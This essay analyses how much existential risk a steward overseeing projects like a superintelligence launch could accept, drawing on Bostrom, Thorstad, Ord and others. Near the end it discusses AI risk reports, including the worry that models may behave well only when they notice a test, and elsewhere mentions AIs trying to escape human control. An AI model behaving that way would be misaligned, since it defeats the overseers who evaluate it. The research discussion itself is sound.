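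The right amount to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones ran 10 million simulations with an extinction risk between 0% and 2% and a wide range of assumptions about how much spending could reduce it. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the remaining third it was almost always zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Jones gave no weight to future generations in these simulations. For comparison, he estimates that the United States in effect spent 4% of GDP to reduce a 0.3% mortality risk from Covid-19.

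A steward should therefore do more than check that a project's benefits exceed its risks. If a developer could halve a 1% extinction risk for a few per cent of GDP, the steward should require that first, even if the project would pass that test without it.

### Who should decide

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticizes Bostrom's paper for measuring only how long and how well people live, when people also have preferences about other things, including what happens after their deaths. Häggström is one of the existing people whose interests the calculation is supposed to represent, yet it omits his concern for future generations. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

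Bostrom discusses concern only for other people who are already alive. Grandparents may want to wait for the sake of their grandchildren, and the young may want to hurry for the sake of their grandparents, and he expects these wishes roughly to cancel out. But no opposing wish offsets the wish for humanity to continue. He also observes that what people say they want may not match their interests, since they may be wrong about the risk or about how good life could become. Häggström anticipates this reply and calls it paternalism, which he wouldn't accept when it means a 95% chance that everyone dies.

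Häggström also demands consent. He concedes that requiring it from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom doesn't mention consent. The surgery comparison makes the omission worse, because a surgeon who operated on an unwilling patient couldn't defend himself by pointing to the patient's improved life expectancy.

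A majority vote would not settle everything, because refusing to launch also harms people. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, and giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the best launch date forward. Jones reaches a similar conclusion about income, because people with very little gain more from each increase in consumption. A healthy majority in rich countries could vote to wait 30 years and leave a great many others to die in the meantime. This is a reason to consult those people, but nobody has shown that they would accept the risk of an early launch.

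Häggström also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way to deny responsibility, by making a provocative case for haste and then retreating to the position that he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom says early on that he is considering only one moral view, and writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Working out what one moral view implies is ordinary philosophy, and his papers of 2003 and 2013 did the same for the impersonal view. But in the later paper he also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that it is appropriate only if future people don't count, and a policymaker could easily miss the restriction.

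### Killing most people to save the rest

According to a footnote in Bostrom's paper, the risk x in the 97% limit can stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill, as well as for the probability that it kills everyone. One commenter applied this literally to a case in which someone could give 3% of people 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97% today. Average life expectancy would be 42 years, slightly more than the present 40, so the simple rule would permit what nearly everyone would call an atrocity.

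The commenter then argued that Bostrom's gamble is worse, because the killing would leave 240 million people to have children and rebuild, while a failed launch would leave nobody. The commenter concluded that anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should prefer the killing to the gamble, so those who reject the killing should reject the gamble too.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people in a lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing a technology to develop is not, even if the numbers are the same. A lottery also gives some people centuries of life and others none, while everyone shares the same fate in the gamble on a launch.

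These are good reasons to think the killing is wrong, but they don't justify the rule, which leaves out rights and fairness. A steward needs to consider both if they can forbid a project that raises average life expectancy. The distinction between killing and allowing death also helps a steward less than it helps a bystander, because a steward that approves a launch authorises a particular act that may kill everyone. Jones acknowledges the same gap in his models, which treat a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people think extinction is worse, and accounting for that view would lower his limits.

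### Longer lives by other means

The comparison between 40 years and 1,400 also assumes that medicine makes little progress without superintelligence. If researchers found another way to give people 400 more years, the now-or-never limit would fall from 97% to 71%. The effect on timing is far larger. If safety progress cut the remaining risk by 5% a year, and future years were not discounted, people should wait until the risk fell to about 3%, instead of 32%. That would take 53 years instead of nine, starting from a 50% risk.

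Bostrom accepts the principle, writing that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to postpone a launch for 50 years, since most of them would live to see it. He treats this scenario as a variation on his main results, though, and does not estimate its probability. He expects medical advances to spread slowly because clinical trials and reaching billions of patients take time.

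The omission matters a lot for a steward, which could choose which kinds of AI to permit. Jones lists focusing on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research, as one possible way to reduce the risk. A steward could approve those systems and hold back more general ones. Each year that the approved systems added to people's lives would reduce what people lose by waiting for the general ones.

An extra 1,400 years of life may also not be worth 35 times as much as an extra 40. Few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double the time they have left. Bostrom tries a mild version of this reluctance, taken from studies in health economics, and finds somewhat longer waits. He rejects a stronger version, in which a person who has reached about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. In one study he cites, most hospital patients over 80 would give up at most a month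 of a remaining year for excellent health. The study shows how much old people value their next year, but it doesn't measure how much anyone would value their thousandth. If extra centuries lost value as quickly as extra wealth does in the economists' models, the case for a large gamble would lose its main support.

### A little weight for the future

Many people combine person-affecting and impersonal views, caring most about those now alive and somewhat about those who might come later. Even a small concern for possible future people can completely change the limit on tolerable risk.

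A successful launch would give 8 billion people 1,400 years each, or about 10^13 years of life. If Earth had a population of one billion for the next billion years, those people would live 10^18 years in total. Suppose humanity would have this future whether or not it launched superintelligence. If a steward values a year of life for a future person at one hundred-thousandth of a year for someone alive today, the now-or-never limit falls from 97% to 51%. At one thousandth, it falls to 1.1%.

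The result depends on that long future being likely. Thorstad calculated that if the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, the expected number of future lives is only about 4 billion. A steward that counted each of those lives in full would still accept a 94% risk.

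## Whether the danger will pass

A 94% gamble looks acceptable only because a 20% risk in every century would leave humanity little future to lose. If the danger ends within a century or two, humanity could lose millions of years by taking the same gamble. Much of the disagreement about tolerable risk therefore depends on the factual question of whether high existential risk is a phase that progress can end or will last as long as people have powerful technology. Those who expect it to end soon call the present a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought that some civilisations learn to control their inventions and others destroy themselves.

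### How long to wait

Suppose a successful launch of superintelligence would end existential risk for good, and a failed launch would kill everyone. For a steward that cares only about reaching safety, the quantity that matters is S × p, where S is the probability that humanity survives until the launch and p is the probability that the launch then succeeds.

Each year of waiting lowers S by the background risk, h, and raises p. The steward should wait as long as the gain outweighs the loss, as the pure minimiser does when deciding when to lift its ban. Here, that means waiting as long as the proportional rise in p is larger than h.

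If the launch risk x falls at a continuous rate r, the two effects balance at

x = h/(h + r).

This is Bostrom's stopping rule applied to the whole species instead of one person. The table shows its results for a launch that would carry a 50% risk today.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch once risk is below, at a background risk of 2 in 1,000 | Wait | Launch once risk is below, at a background risk of 1 in a million | Wait |
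|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 110 years | 1 in 10,000 | 850 years |
| 5% | 3.8% | 50 years | 1 in 51,000 | 200 years |
| 10% | 1.9% | 31 years | 1 in 105,000 | 103 years |
| 50% | 0.29% | 7 years | 1 in 690,000 | 18 years |

When the risk falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's person-affecting rule allows a launch after nine years, when the risk has reached 19%. A steward that cares only about humanity's survival waits 31 years, because waiting is much less dangerous for the species than for an individual.

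At Ord's natural risk, the danger of waiting is a thousand times worse than the wasted starlight. At 2 in 1,000 a year, it is two million times worse. Even if a project removed only a thousandth of that risk, delaying it by a year would do 2,000 times more harm through extra danger than through waste. Delaying a project that does nothing for safety adds no such danger.

Under this rule, it also matters who decides when to launch. A government that fears nuclear attack might put its own chance of destruction at 1% a year. If launch risk falls by 10% a year, that government would launch once the risk reached 8.7%. If someone then published a safety technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8%, the government would launch immediately, though humanity would have done better to wait until the risk fell to 1.9%. A steward that controlled every launch could share the technique without causing a premature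 launch.

All of this assumes that success ends the danger. If it only halved the background risk, a steward that wanted humanity to last as long as possible would launch at 0.93% instead of 1.9%, and humanity could then expect to survive about 1,000 years.

### Why faster progress could be safer

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether ordinary economic growth could end the danger. In their first model, the annual hazard depends only on the level of technology. Humanity passes through each level once, so the total risk depends on how long it spends at each one. If a dangerous stretch carries a hazard of 2 in 1,000 a year and takes a century to cross, the chance of surviving it is 82%. Crossing it in half the time raises that chance to 90%.

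Stopping technological development partway is the worst choice, because the hazard then continues forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the world were sent back enough times, a catastrophe would be almost certain. But if more advanced technology never becomes safe, the speed of development makes no difference, because catastrophe is certain anyway.

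Their second model gives a reason to expect safety. Each year a planner chooses x, the share of potential output that people consume, and gives up the rest to reduce danger, through safety spending or bans on risky production. With A for the level of technology and k for a constant, the hazard is

k × A^α × x^β.

In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people still consume the same share, the hazard doubles. If they hold consumption at its old level and put all the growth into safety, the hazard halves.

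People in a poor society value extra consumption highly and have a less valuable future to protect, so the planner lets them consume everything and the hazard rises with technology. As they get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, and eventually the planner gives up enough consumption for the hazard to fall. Economists have proposed a similar rise and fall for pollution, known as the environmental Kuznets curve.

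Whether humanity can survive indefinitely depends on the curvature of utility, the same quantity that drove Jones's results. If the curvature is above 1, the hazard eventually falls fast enough for the total risk to stay finite. At exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, and the total risk grows without limit. Below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level.

The simulation uses a curvature of 1.5, 2% growth and a 2% discount rate. It starts in 1949 and sets today's hazard at about 1 in 1,000 a year. The hazard rises for roughly another 25 years before falling, and humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points, because people skip ten dangerous years. A project that brought all technology forward by ten years could therefore carry a one-off risk of about 1.1% and still break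 even, compared with 1 in 100 million under Bostrom's exchange rate.

But even in this model, the danger passes slowly. Less than a tenth of the remaining risk comes before the peak. In the long run, the hazard declines by about 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve.

### When speed makes things worse

The result requires everything that affects risk to speed up together. It can fail if safety tools improve on a fixed schedule while other people speed up dangerous technology. In one version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, technology grows with the square root of time, and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving forever. If technology instead grows with time to the power of 1.5 and the safety tools stay on the same schedule, the chance falls to zero. A steward could cause this by approving dangerous projects quickly and assuming safety research would keep up.

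Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that the planner sets safety policy optimally, given its discount rate. They conclude that slowing technology would reduce total risk only if policy failed badly for a long time. Policy may be failing in this way now. They cite an argument by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that governments do far too little about existential risk even by conventional economic standards. A competent steward would be closer to the planner than any government is, so under the model it should welcome progress in general and severely restrict dangerous uses. This is consistent with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's warning that their result is not an argument against regulation.

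Moving faster can also increase the danger if the risk comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, running the same experiments sooner doesn't change the total. But if crowding experiments together makes each one more dangerous, so that doubling the pace quadruples the annual risk, the total risk doubles even though the work takes half as long. Safety measures can offset this when one measure covers many experiments, as monitoring wastewater for new diseases does, but protective equipment that every laboratory must buy separately lacks this advantage.

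A revised version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), finds that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate may still have a limit, because beyond some speed the extra danger from experiments can outweigh the benefit of leaving a risky state sooner. But the safest rate is above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk.

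One participant in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that if risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high, stagnation might be better. That could be true if humanity's future is short anyway. But suppose humanity could either stay where it is, with a 1 in a million risk of extinction each year, or accept a 90% chance of extinction for a 10% chance of a billion safe years. Staying gives an expected million years, and taking the gamble gives 100 million. Stagnation looks even worse at today's estimated hazards. The participant argues more convincingly that people can spend a larger share of their income on safety without faster economic growth.

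The model doesn't guarantee that the danger will pass. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 version, catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and research yields less and less. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of that version, raised some strong objections and concluded that readers shouldn't change their views much because of it.

### How high risk lowers the stakes

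People usually assume that a higher existential risk makes reducing it more valuable. Thorstad argues the opposite in *High risk, low reward*. If every century of human life has value v and carries the same risk r, the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a 20% risk per century, the future is worth 4v, and halving the risk for this century alone raises that to 4.5v. At a 2% risk, the future is worth 49v, and halving this century's risk raises that to 49.5v. The gain is half a century's value in both cases. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds exactly fv, so even eliminating it adds only one century's value.

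Pessimism about existential risk lowers the value of reducing it even more if later centuries are better than this one. If the value of a century grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 50,000 times the value of the present century when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5 times when it is 20%.

If a steward could cut risk by a fraction f in every century, not just this one, the gain would be f/(1 − f) × v/r, where v is the value of a century and r is the starting risk per century. A permanent 10% cut from a starting risk of 20% is worth only about half a century. If the steward brought the risk down to 1 in 10,000 per century and kept it there, the future would be worth about 10,000 centuries instead of four. Avoiding Thorstad's conclusion this way requires a very large and lasting cut, which amounts to ending the time of perils.

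The danger also has to end soon. Thorstad calculates the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk starts at 20% per century and then falls.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 0.1 |

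In the same model, a project with a one-off 1% risk of extinction shortens humanity's expected future by four years if the background risk stays at 20% per century forever. If the background risk falls to 0.01% per century after two centuries, the expected loss is about 6,400 years.

Thorstad doubts that risk will fall that far. Pessimists think risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will be more powerful. Growing wisdom might help, but Thorstad finds the idea vague. A country with 5% of the world's population already has reason to protect that 5%, so uniting humanity would make safety at most 20 times as important to its government. Voters might also reject leaders far more patient than themselves. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Thorstad doubts that a few Martian colonists could stop a superintelligence that had taken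 over the Earth.

Thorstad thinks the argument from wealth is among the best, but he objects that the 2020 model made risk depend on consumption, while pessimists attribute it to technology. The 2024 model makes hazard depend directly on technology, which answers much of that objection. It doesn't address another objection, that safety technology can itself be dangerous. Equipment for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it, and some pessimists oppose developing it for that reason.

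### Could AI end it?

In a footnote, Thorstad mentions but sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under one entity that could manage every risk. Larks, commenting on *Summary* (Harris, 2023), a digest of Thorstad's paper, objected that this possibility is the main reason most people expect the danger to pass. Another commenter, titotal, replied that a single paper can't cover everything and that it is unproven that an AI could remove nearly all risk forever.

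Larks is right that the omission matters, especially for an AI steward, which is an example of what Thorstad leaves out. Thorstad's doubts about divided nations and impatient voters apply much less to a steward that could coordinate everyone and plan centuries ahead. But such a steward might not be safe, and it might not stay in charge.

Wei Dai, another commenter, asked what could keep risk at 10% per century forever. Once people had discovered nearly all possible technology, they could build defences against every known danger, and no new invention would surprise them. Only a threat with no practical defence would keep the risk high, and Wei Dai put the chance that one exists at perhaps 20%. A software engineer in the same discussion suggested that AI systems could be such a threat, because they might try to escape human control in every century for as long as they were much cleverer than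 people.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that humanity may face some dangers only once. The danger from superintelligence, for example, may never return if people survive its arrival or if it turns out to be impossible. The essay puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% to 10%. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the author called the figure a subjective judgement.

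Uncertainty about a constant hazard has a similar effect. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks the Stern Review's extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 a year is at least ten times too high. If annual risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 are equally likely to be correct, humanity has about an 18% chance of lasting 10,000 years. Averaging the two rates first would give 0.4%. The longer humanity survives, the more likely it is that the lower rate is correct, so the estimated hazard falls even if the true one never changes.

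These replies defend the value of a long future by assuming an unusual event. One commenter on *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* observed that the case for reducing risk then depends on a dangerous technology that can also remove other dangers. People who don't believe in superintelligence have little reason to accept that case. They could still expect wealth or the settlement of many star systems to bring safety, but both would probably take longer.

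### Matching the limit to the danger

If the danger is temporary, a one-off allowance is suitable, meaning a total amount of risk that the steward may take to get humanity to safety. A background risk of 2 in 1,000 a year that would end by itself after 50 years adds up to 9.5%. A project that ended it today could justify a one-off risk of up to 9.5%, or less if waiting would make the project safer. With ten years of danger left, it could justify at most 2%. The allowance should therefore shrink as the danger nears its end, and afterwards the steward should apply limits suited to a long future, such as Bostrom's exchange rate. While the danger lasts, all projects have to share a single allowance, because many applicants will describe theirs as the last dangerous step.

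If people can keep reducing a lasting danger but never end it, the total risk matters more than the risk from any single step. The steward needs a risk budget or a falling ceiling, as in Ord's example of risk that declines by a tenth each century. A ceiling that starts at 1 in 100,000 a year and falls by 0.4% a year, the long-run rate in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, allows a total risk of only 0.25% over all time. A falling ceiling works well for steady hazards, such as stored weapons, while a budget works better for occasional launches.

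Neither helps if nobody can reduce the danger. If the risk stays at 20% per century, humanity can expect to last about 450 years, whatever total the steward's makers choose. Avoiding a year's delay would then justify an added risk of about 1 in 450.

If the steward doesn't know which case it faces, a modest chance of lasting safety dominates the calculation, as the 1% chance of a billion-year future did. If there is a 10% chance that risk falls to 0.01% per century after two centuries, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%, the expected loss from a given one-off risk is 160 times as large as it would be if the danger were certain to last.

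### Evidence that would settle it

Waiting to see whether humanity survives is too slow a way to learn how large the risk is. The chance of surviving 80 years of nuclear weapons is 85% if the risk is 2 in 1,000 a year and 98% if it is 2 in 10,000, so humanity's survival so far barely favours the lower figure. Favouring the lower figure by ten to one would take nearly 1,300 years of survival.

Evidence about the causes of risk could arrive sooner. Laboratories could record whether accidents per experiment rise when research speeds up, which would show whether haste is dangerous in itself. Economists could measure whether societies give up a growing share of their income for safety as they get richer. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the true sacrifice is much larger, because regulation also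 reduces consumption. But for their model to hold, spending must eventually grow fast enough to make the hazard fall.

The most useful evidence about AI would come from dangers that it could reduce before anyone put it in charge. If AI-assisted detection and vaccines made a deadly pandemic less likely year after year, even as genetic engineering became cheaper, that would support the idea that defence can overtake attack. It would count against that idea if physicists found a threat with no possible defence, such as an experiment that could make space collapse. A steward would have to forbid that experiment for as long as anyone could run it.

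## Whether such small probabilities can be known

A steward can enforce a limit of 1 in a million only if it can tell which projects meet that limit. People usually measure a risk by counting how often the disaster happens, but for human extinction the count is always zero.

### What survival proves

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate the highest annual hazard, h, that is still consistent with n years without a catastrophe. They choose the value of h that would make such a record only 5% likely. The chance of surviving n years is about exp(−hn), and exp(−3) is roughly 0.05, so h is about 3/n.

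It would take 3 million years without a catastrophe, about 15 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed, to show in this way that the hazard is below 1 in a million a year. Showing that it is below 1 in 100 million would take 300 million years. Humanity's 200,000 years give an upper bound on natural risk of 1.5 in 100,000 a year, which is 15 times Ord's best estimate. The 80 years since the first nuclear weapons give a much weaker bound of about 1 in 27 a year.

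Airlines can collect evidence much faster. At 100,000 flights a day, ten months without a serious accident would show that the rate is below 1 in 10 million flights.

Even the bound from 200,000 years may be too low, because anyone who can check the record has survived. If accidents of physics destroyed nearly every inhabited planet, the few remaining observers would still look back on a history like ours. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom raised this problem in 2005, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg recount in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), and got around it by considering when planets form. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on ones that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. From this they concluded that particle colliders carry a risk below 1 in a trillion a year.

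The bias is weaker for dangers that also occur on smaller scales. Geologists can count eruptions that were too small to end a species, and craters on the Moon record impacts whether or not anyone on Earth would have survived them. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of check, comparing a model's predictions for small, common disasters with what has happened.

Engineers estimate small probabilities by multiplying larger ones. If a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail together, and each fails 1 time in 100, the chance of all three failing is 1 in a million. About 300 trials of each safeguard without a failure would support the 1 in 100 figure. That is 900 trials in total, compared with the 3 million needed to test the combined probability directly. But the multiplication works only if the safeguards fail independently. If a power cut would disable all three and has a 1 in 1,000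 chance of happening, the chance of all three failing is at least 1 in 1,000.

### When the safety argument is wrong

For an experiment that nobody has run before, a small probability has to come from a theoretical argument. Suppose physicists calculate a 1 in a billion chance that an experiment destroys the world. Ord and colleagues point out that this is the probability of disaster if the physicists' argument is sound. With X for the disaster and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

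P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Physicists might calculate that an experiment has a 1 in a billion chance of destroying the world, using an argument that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If the experiment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the world when the argument is wrong, the possibility of error contributes a risk of 1 in a million. The experiment is then about a thousand times as dangerous as the physicists calculated.

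A lower calculated probability hardly reduces the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of a probability below 10^-40 that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's largest particle collider, would cause a disaster. With the same two allowances for error, the total would still be 1 in a million.

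| Chance that the argument is wrong | Chance of disaster if it is wrong | Total risk if the calculated risk is 1 in a billion | Total risk if it is 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 2 in a trillion |

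Some evidence supports the first column. Journals in a large biomedical database retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers, but one statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right. Particle physicists may well be more careful, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are many orders of magnitude more reliable.

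An estimate can be wrong because of a mistake in the calculations, the model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, using a theory that left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered.

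Long arguments offer more opportunities for error. The CERN group needed about 30 steps to reach its bound on the risk from Brookhaven's collider. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being mistaken, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong. The collider had run for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the original safety reviewers had overlooked the bias in survivors' records. The flaw turned out to be harmless, because Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected bound on the risk was lower.

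Nobody has comparable evidence for the figures in the second column. Many errors don't change the conclusion, and an experiment that resembles something that happens constantly in nature should get a much lower figure than one that is entirely new. So the example shows that a calculated risk of 1 in a billion can't be taken at face value, but it doesn't show that the true risk is 1 in a million.

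On the assumptions in the example, the physics experiment's chance of destroying the world rises from one in a trillion to one in a million. That is 800,000 times the limit set by extending the British 50-death criterion in proportion. At Bostrom's exchange rate, the experiment would have to bring settlement forward by a thousand years to justify the risk.

Taken to an extreme, this reasoning might forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, without a plausible mechanism, keeping hold of the pencil is just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. They also consider whether their own argument is wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance that people should accept the calculated 1 in a billion, the average probability is still about 1 in 10 million.

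Independent arguments can lower the risk further. Steven Giddings and Mangano gave three reasons to think that black holes from the LHC would be harmless:

- Theory predicts that they would evaporate almost immediately.
- If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays.
- If they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

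If three arguments each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be 1 in a billion. But if they shared an assumption with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being false, that assumption would account for nearly all the remaining risk.

### Managers and engineers

People who estimate a risk often have a stake in the answer. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven, NASA managers told the official inquiry that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the inquiry, found that NASA engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches, as Price recounts.

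The flight record couldn't have settled the disagreement beforehand. NASA lost *Challenger* on the 25th shuttle flight, and the 24 successful flights before it were compatible with any risk up to about 1 in 8. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million.

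Cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, seals in the booster rockets. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied them, had predicted a catastrophe six months earlier. On the eve of the launch, they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

A steward that relied on applicants' figures could make the same mistake. A strict limit also gives applicants a reason to keep adjusting their assumptions until the calculated risk falls below it. The steward should therefore hear directly from the people who know a project best, and ask what would have to be true for the official figure to be wrong.

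### Numbers for AI

AI companies mostly don't say how much risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%.

No company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or badly injured thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but didn't specify what probability of such harm was unacceptable. xAI set its threshold for harm from misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind set no acceptance criteria for misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers didn't intend.

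A steward couldn't use any of these policies as a risk ceiling, because almost every dangerous technology has some chance of killing a hundred people. Stelling and colleagues assessed only written commitments, so the companies may have had stricter internal limits. Some of the policies have also changed. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a new version of its policy in February 2026.

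The lack of an agreed method is part of the difficulty. In their 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues list how to determine an acceptable risk as an open problem, and describe a lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI in general. They add that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. An estimate of the total risk is too low if it leaves out unlisted scenarios.

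Experts outside the companies have given numerical estimates. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons and could change their own ratings. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations and governments took no additional measures against them. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With practical safeguards in place, five risks remained above 10% and all 24 were above 5%.

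A catastrophe here meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy or privacy. The first two thresholds differ by a factor of a hundred, since $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths at $10 million per death, a typical American value. A disaster of either size could leave humanity's long-term prospects intact, so a steward can't treat these figures as estimates of existential risk.

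The figures are also hard to add up. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But many of the rated risks overlap. An AI that helped someone make a bioweapon, for example, could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk. If the same few disasters accounted for all the ratings, the total could be close to 22%. Saeri and colleagues describe the ratings as expert beliefs, not calibrated frequencies.

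Anthropic regularly publishes assessments of the risks from its models, but it states its main conclusions in words rather than numbers. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) describes the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely". The overall rating for misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low" since the previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A steward with a numerical limit couldn't tell from those words whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

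Anthropic supports the "very unlikely" claim with several weaker claims, including some based on its experience with earlier models and on tests of the current ones. This resembles Ord and colleagues' recommendation to use multiple arguments, but Anthropic's arguments may not be independent. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they behave well only when they notice a test, the evidence from both earlier and current models could be misleading for the same reason.

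METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent one. They thought the company's case fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. An estimate based on the models' limited capabilities may not apply to the next, more capable model.

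Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, which limited what they could check.

More access doesn't necessarily settle the question. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the catastrophic risk from AI that automates research was low, but that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. METR had seen extensive private data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. If they can't tell whether a model has crossed a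 broad threshold, they have little hope of distinguishing a risk of 1 in a million from 1 in 10 million.

### Working with rough numbers

A steward doesn't need to know a project's exact risk if it has good evidence that the risk is below the limit. An upper bound is most convincing when similar events have already happened many times in nature without disaster, as cosmic-ray collisions have in the case of particle colliders. Advanced AI has no natural counterpart, so a bound on its risk depends much more on arguments and tests.

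The rule of three also applies to arguments. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 safety arguments of a certain kind are seriously wrong, someone would have to check 3,000 and find no serious error. Regulators could test the reviewers by planting mistakes in safety reports and counting how many they catch. They could also give the same report to two separate teams. If each team finds 20 errors, and 10 of those are found by both, the report probably contains about 40, including about 10 that neither team found.

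Price defends rough numbers because people who manage risks often have nothing better and still have to choose. The *Challenger* engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was imprecise, but it showed that the shuttle was nowhere near the managers' target. Similarly, a project with an estimated 1% risk of extinction exceeds a limit of 1 in a million even if the estimate is a thousand times too high.

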